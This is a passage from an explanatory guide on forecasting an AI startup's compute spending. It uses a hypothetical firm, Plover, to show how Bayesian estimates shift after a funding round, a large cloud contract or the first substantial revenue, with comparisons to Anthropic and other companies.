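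A new funding round can suddenly change a startup's compute budget. Mirendil's $200 million seed round in June 2026, at a valuation of around $1 billion according to Rojas, implied a compute budget of about $70 million a year. Its $1 billion round in November raised that to $350 million. A forecast made in July would have been out of date by Christmas, even if it had been right about everything knowable at the time.

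The probabilities need Bayes' rule, which weights each branch by how often companies on it produce the new evidence. Among the fourteen startups, all three that reached the frontier had raised at least $1 billion by the end of 2024. So had three of the eight that followed or narrowed, and one of the three that left. Treating Plover's second round as the same kind of evidence gives

0.15 × 1 ÷ (0.15 × 1 + 0.60 × 3/8 + 0.25 × 1/3) = 0.33.

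The chance of staying at the frontier rises from 15% to 33%, while the chance of narrowing falls to 49% and the chance of leaving falls to 18%. With the larger budget for 2028, the mean for 2031 rises from $15 billion to about $39 billion and the median from $1.3 billion to about $8.7 billion. These rates are based on very few companies. The 33% is also slightly high, because the real chance that a future frontier company raises a big second round is a little under 100%.

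The forecast should not go further than this, because Inflection raised almost six times as much in its second round as in its first and still stopped competing at the frontier nine months later. If Plover hasn't raised a second round by mid-2028, the forecaster should cut its frontier probability sharply, because without that round its money will already have run out.

### Revising after a large cloud contract

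A forecaster should count each payment on a large contract in the year when the startup uses the chips, and separate the payments the startup must make from those it can cancel. Cape Fear Advisors do this for Anthropic, whose schedule of longer-term commitments lists $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, excluding leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September.

Suppose that in mid-2028 Plover signs a five-year contract worth $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year, with chips arriving in January 2029. The contract sets a minimum for Plover's spending in 2029, so it raises the narrowing path for that year from $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. It doesn't change the frontier path, whose $4.3 billion for that year already includes chips, so adding the contract would count the same chips twice.

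If Plover can leave the contract on 90 days' notice, only about $300 million is firm. The chips may also arrive late if the supplier still has to borrow money or build the data centre. The forecaster should also check that Plover has the cash for at least the first year of payments. Stability AI's suppliers released it from about $300 million of commitments that it could never have met.

A compute contract is weaker evidence than a funding round about which branch a startup is on. A startup can sign for $6 billion of compute before it has the money, so the contract is mostly evidence that it hopes to raise it, whereas investors who put in $5 billion have already handed over their money.

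### Revising after the first substantial revenue

Early revenue barely affects the compute budget. If Plover earns $50 million in 2028 and spends about 60% of it on compute, as AI companies usually do, that adds $30 million to a budget of at least $500 million. At $1 billion of revenue, the same share would add $600 million, a significant increase.

Once revenue exceeds the compute bill, the forecaster can stop using funding rounds and predict compute spending as a share of next year's revenue. Anthropic's share was between 48% and 72% in the first three quarters of 2026. Revenue then becomes the difficult part to forecast. It is extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion of revenue to more than double it in a year (You and Bye), yet Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025.

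Applying a startup's revenue growth rate to its compute spending would be a mistake. According to Futurum Group's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue multiplied by more than eleven during 2024 and by nine during 2025, while its compute expense multiplied by about 5.6 and 3.0. Revenue had started far below compute expense and was catching up.

Revenue growth also helps the forecaster judge which branch Plover is on, but only when compared with the market's growth. Azhar estimates that AI companies' combined revenue was running at $345 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, 4.2 times the level of a year earlier. A startup whose sales triple in such a market is losing market share. If Plover's revenue grows more slowly than the market's for a year or so while it is still small, the forecaster should move probability from the frontier branch to the narrowing one.
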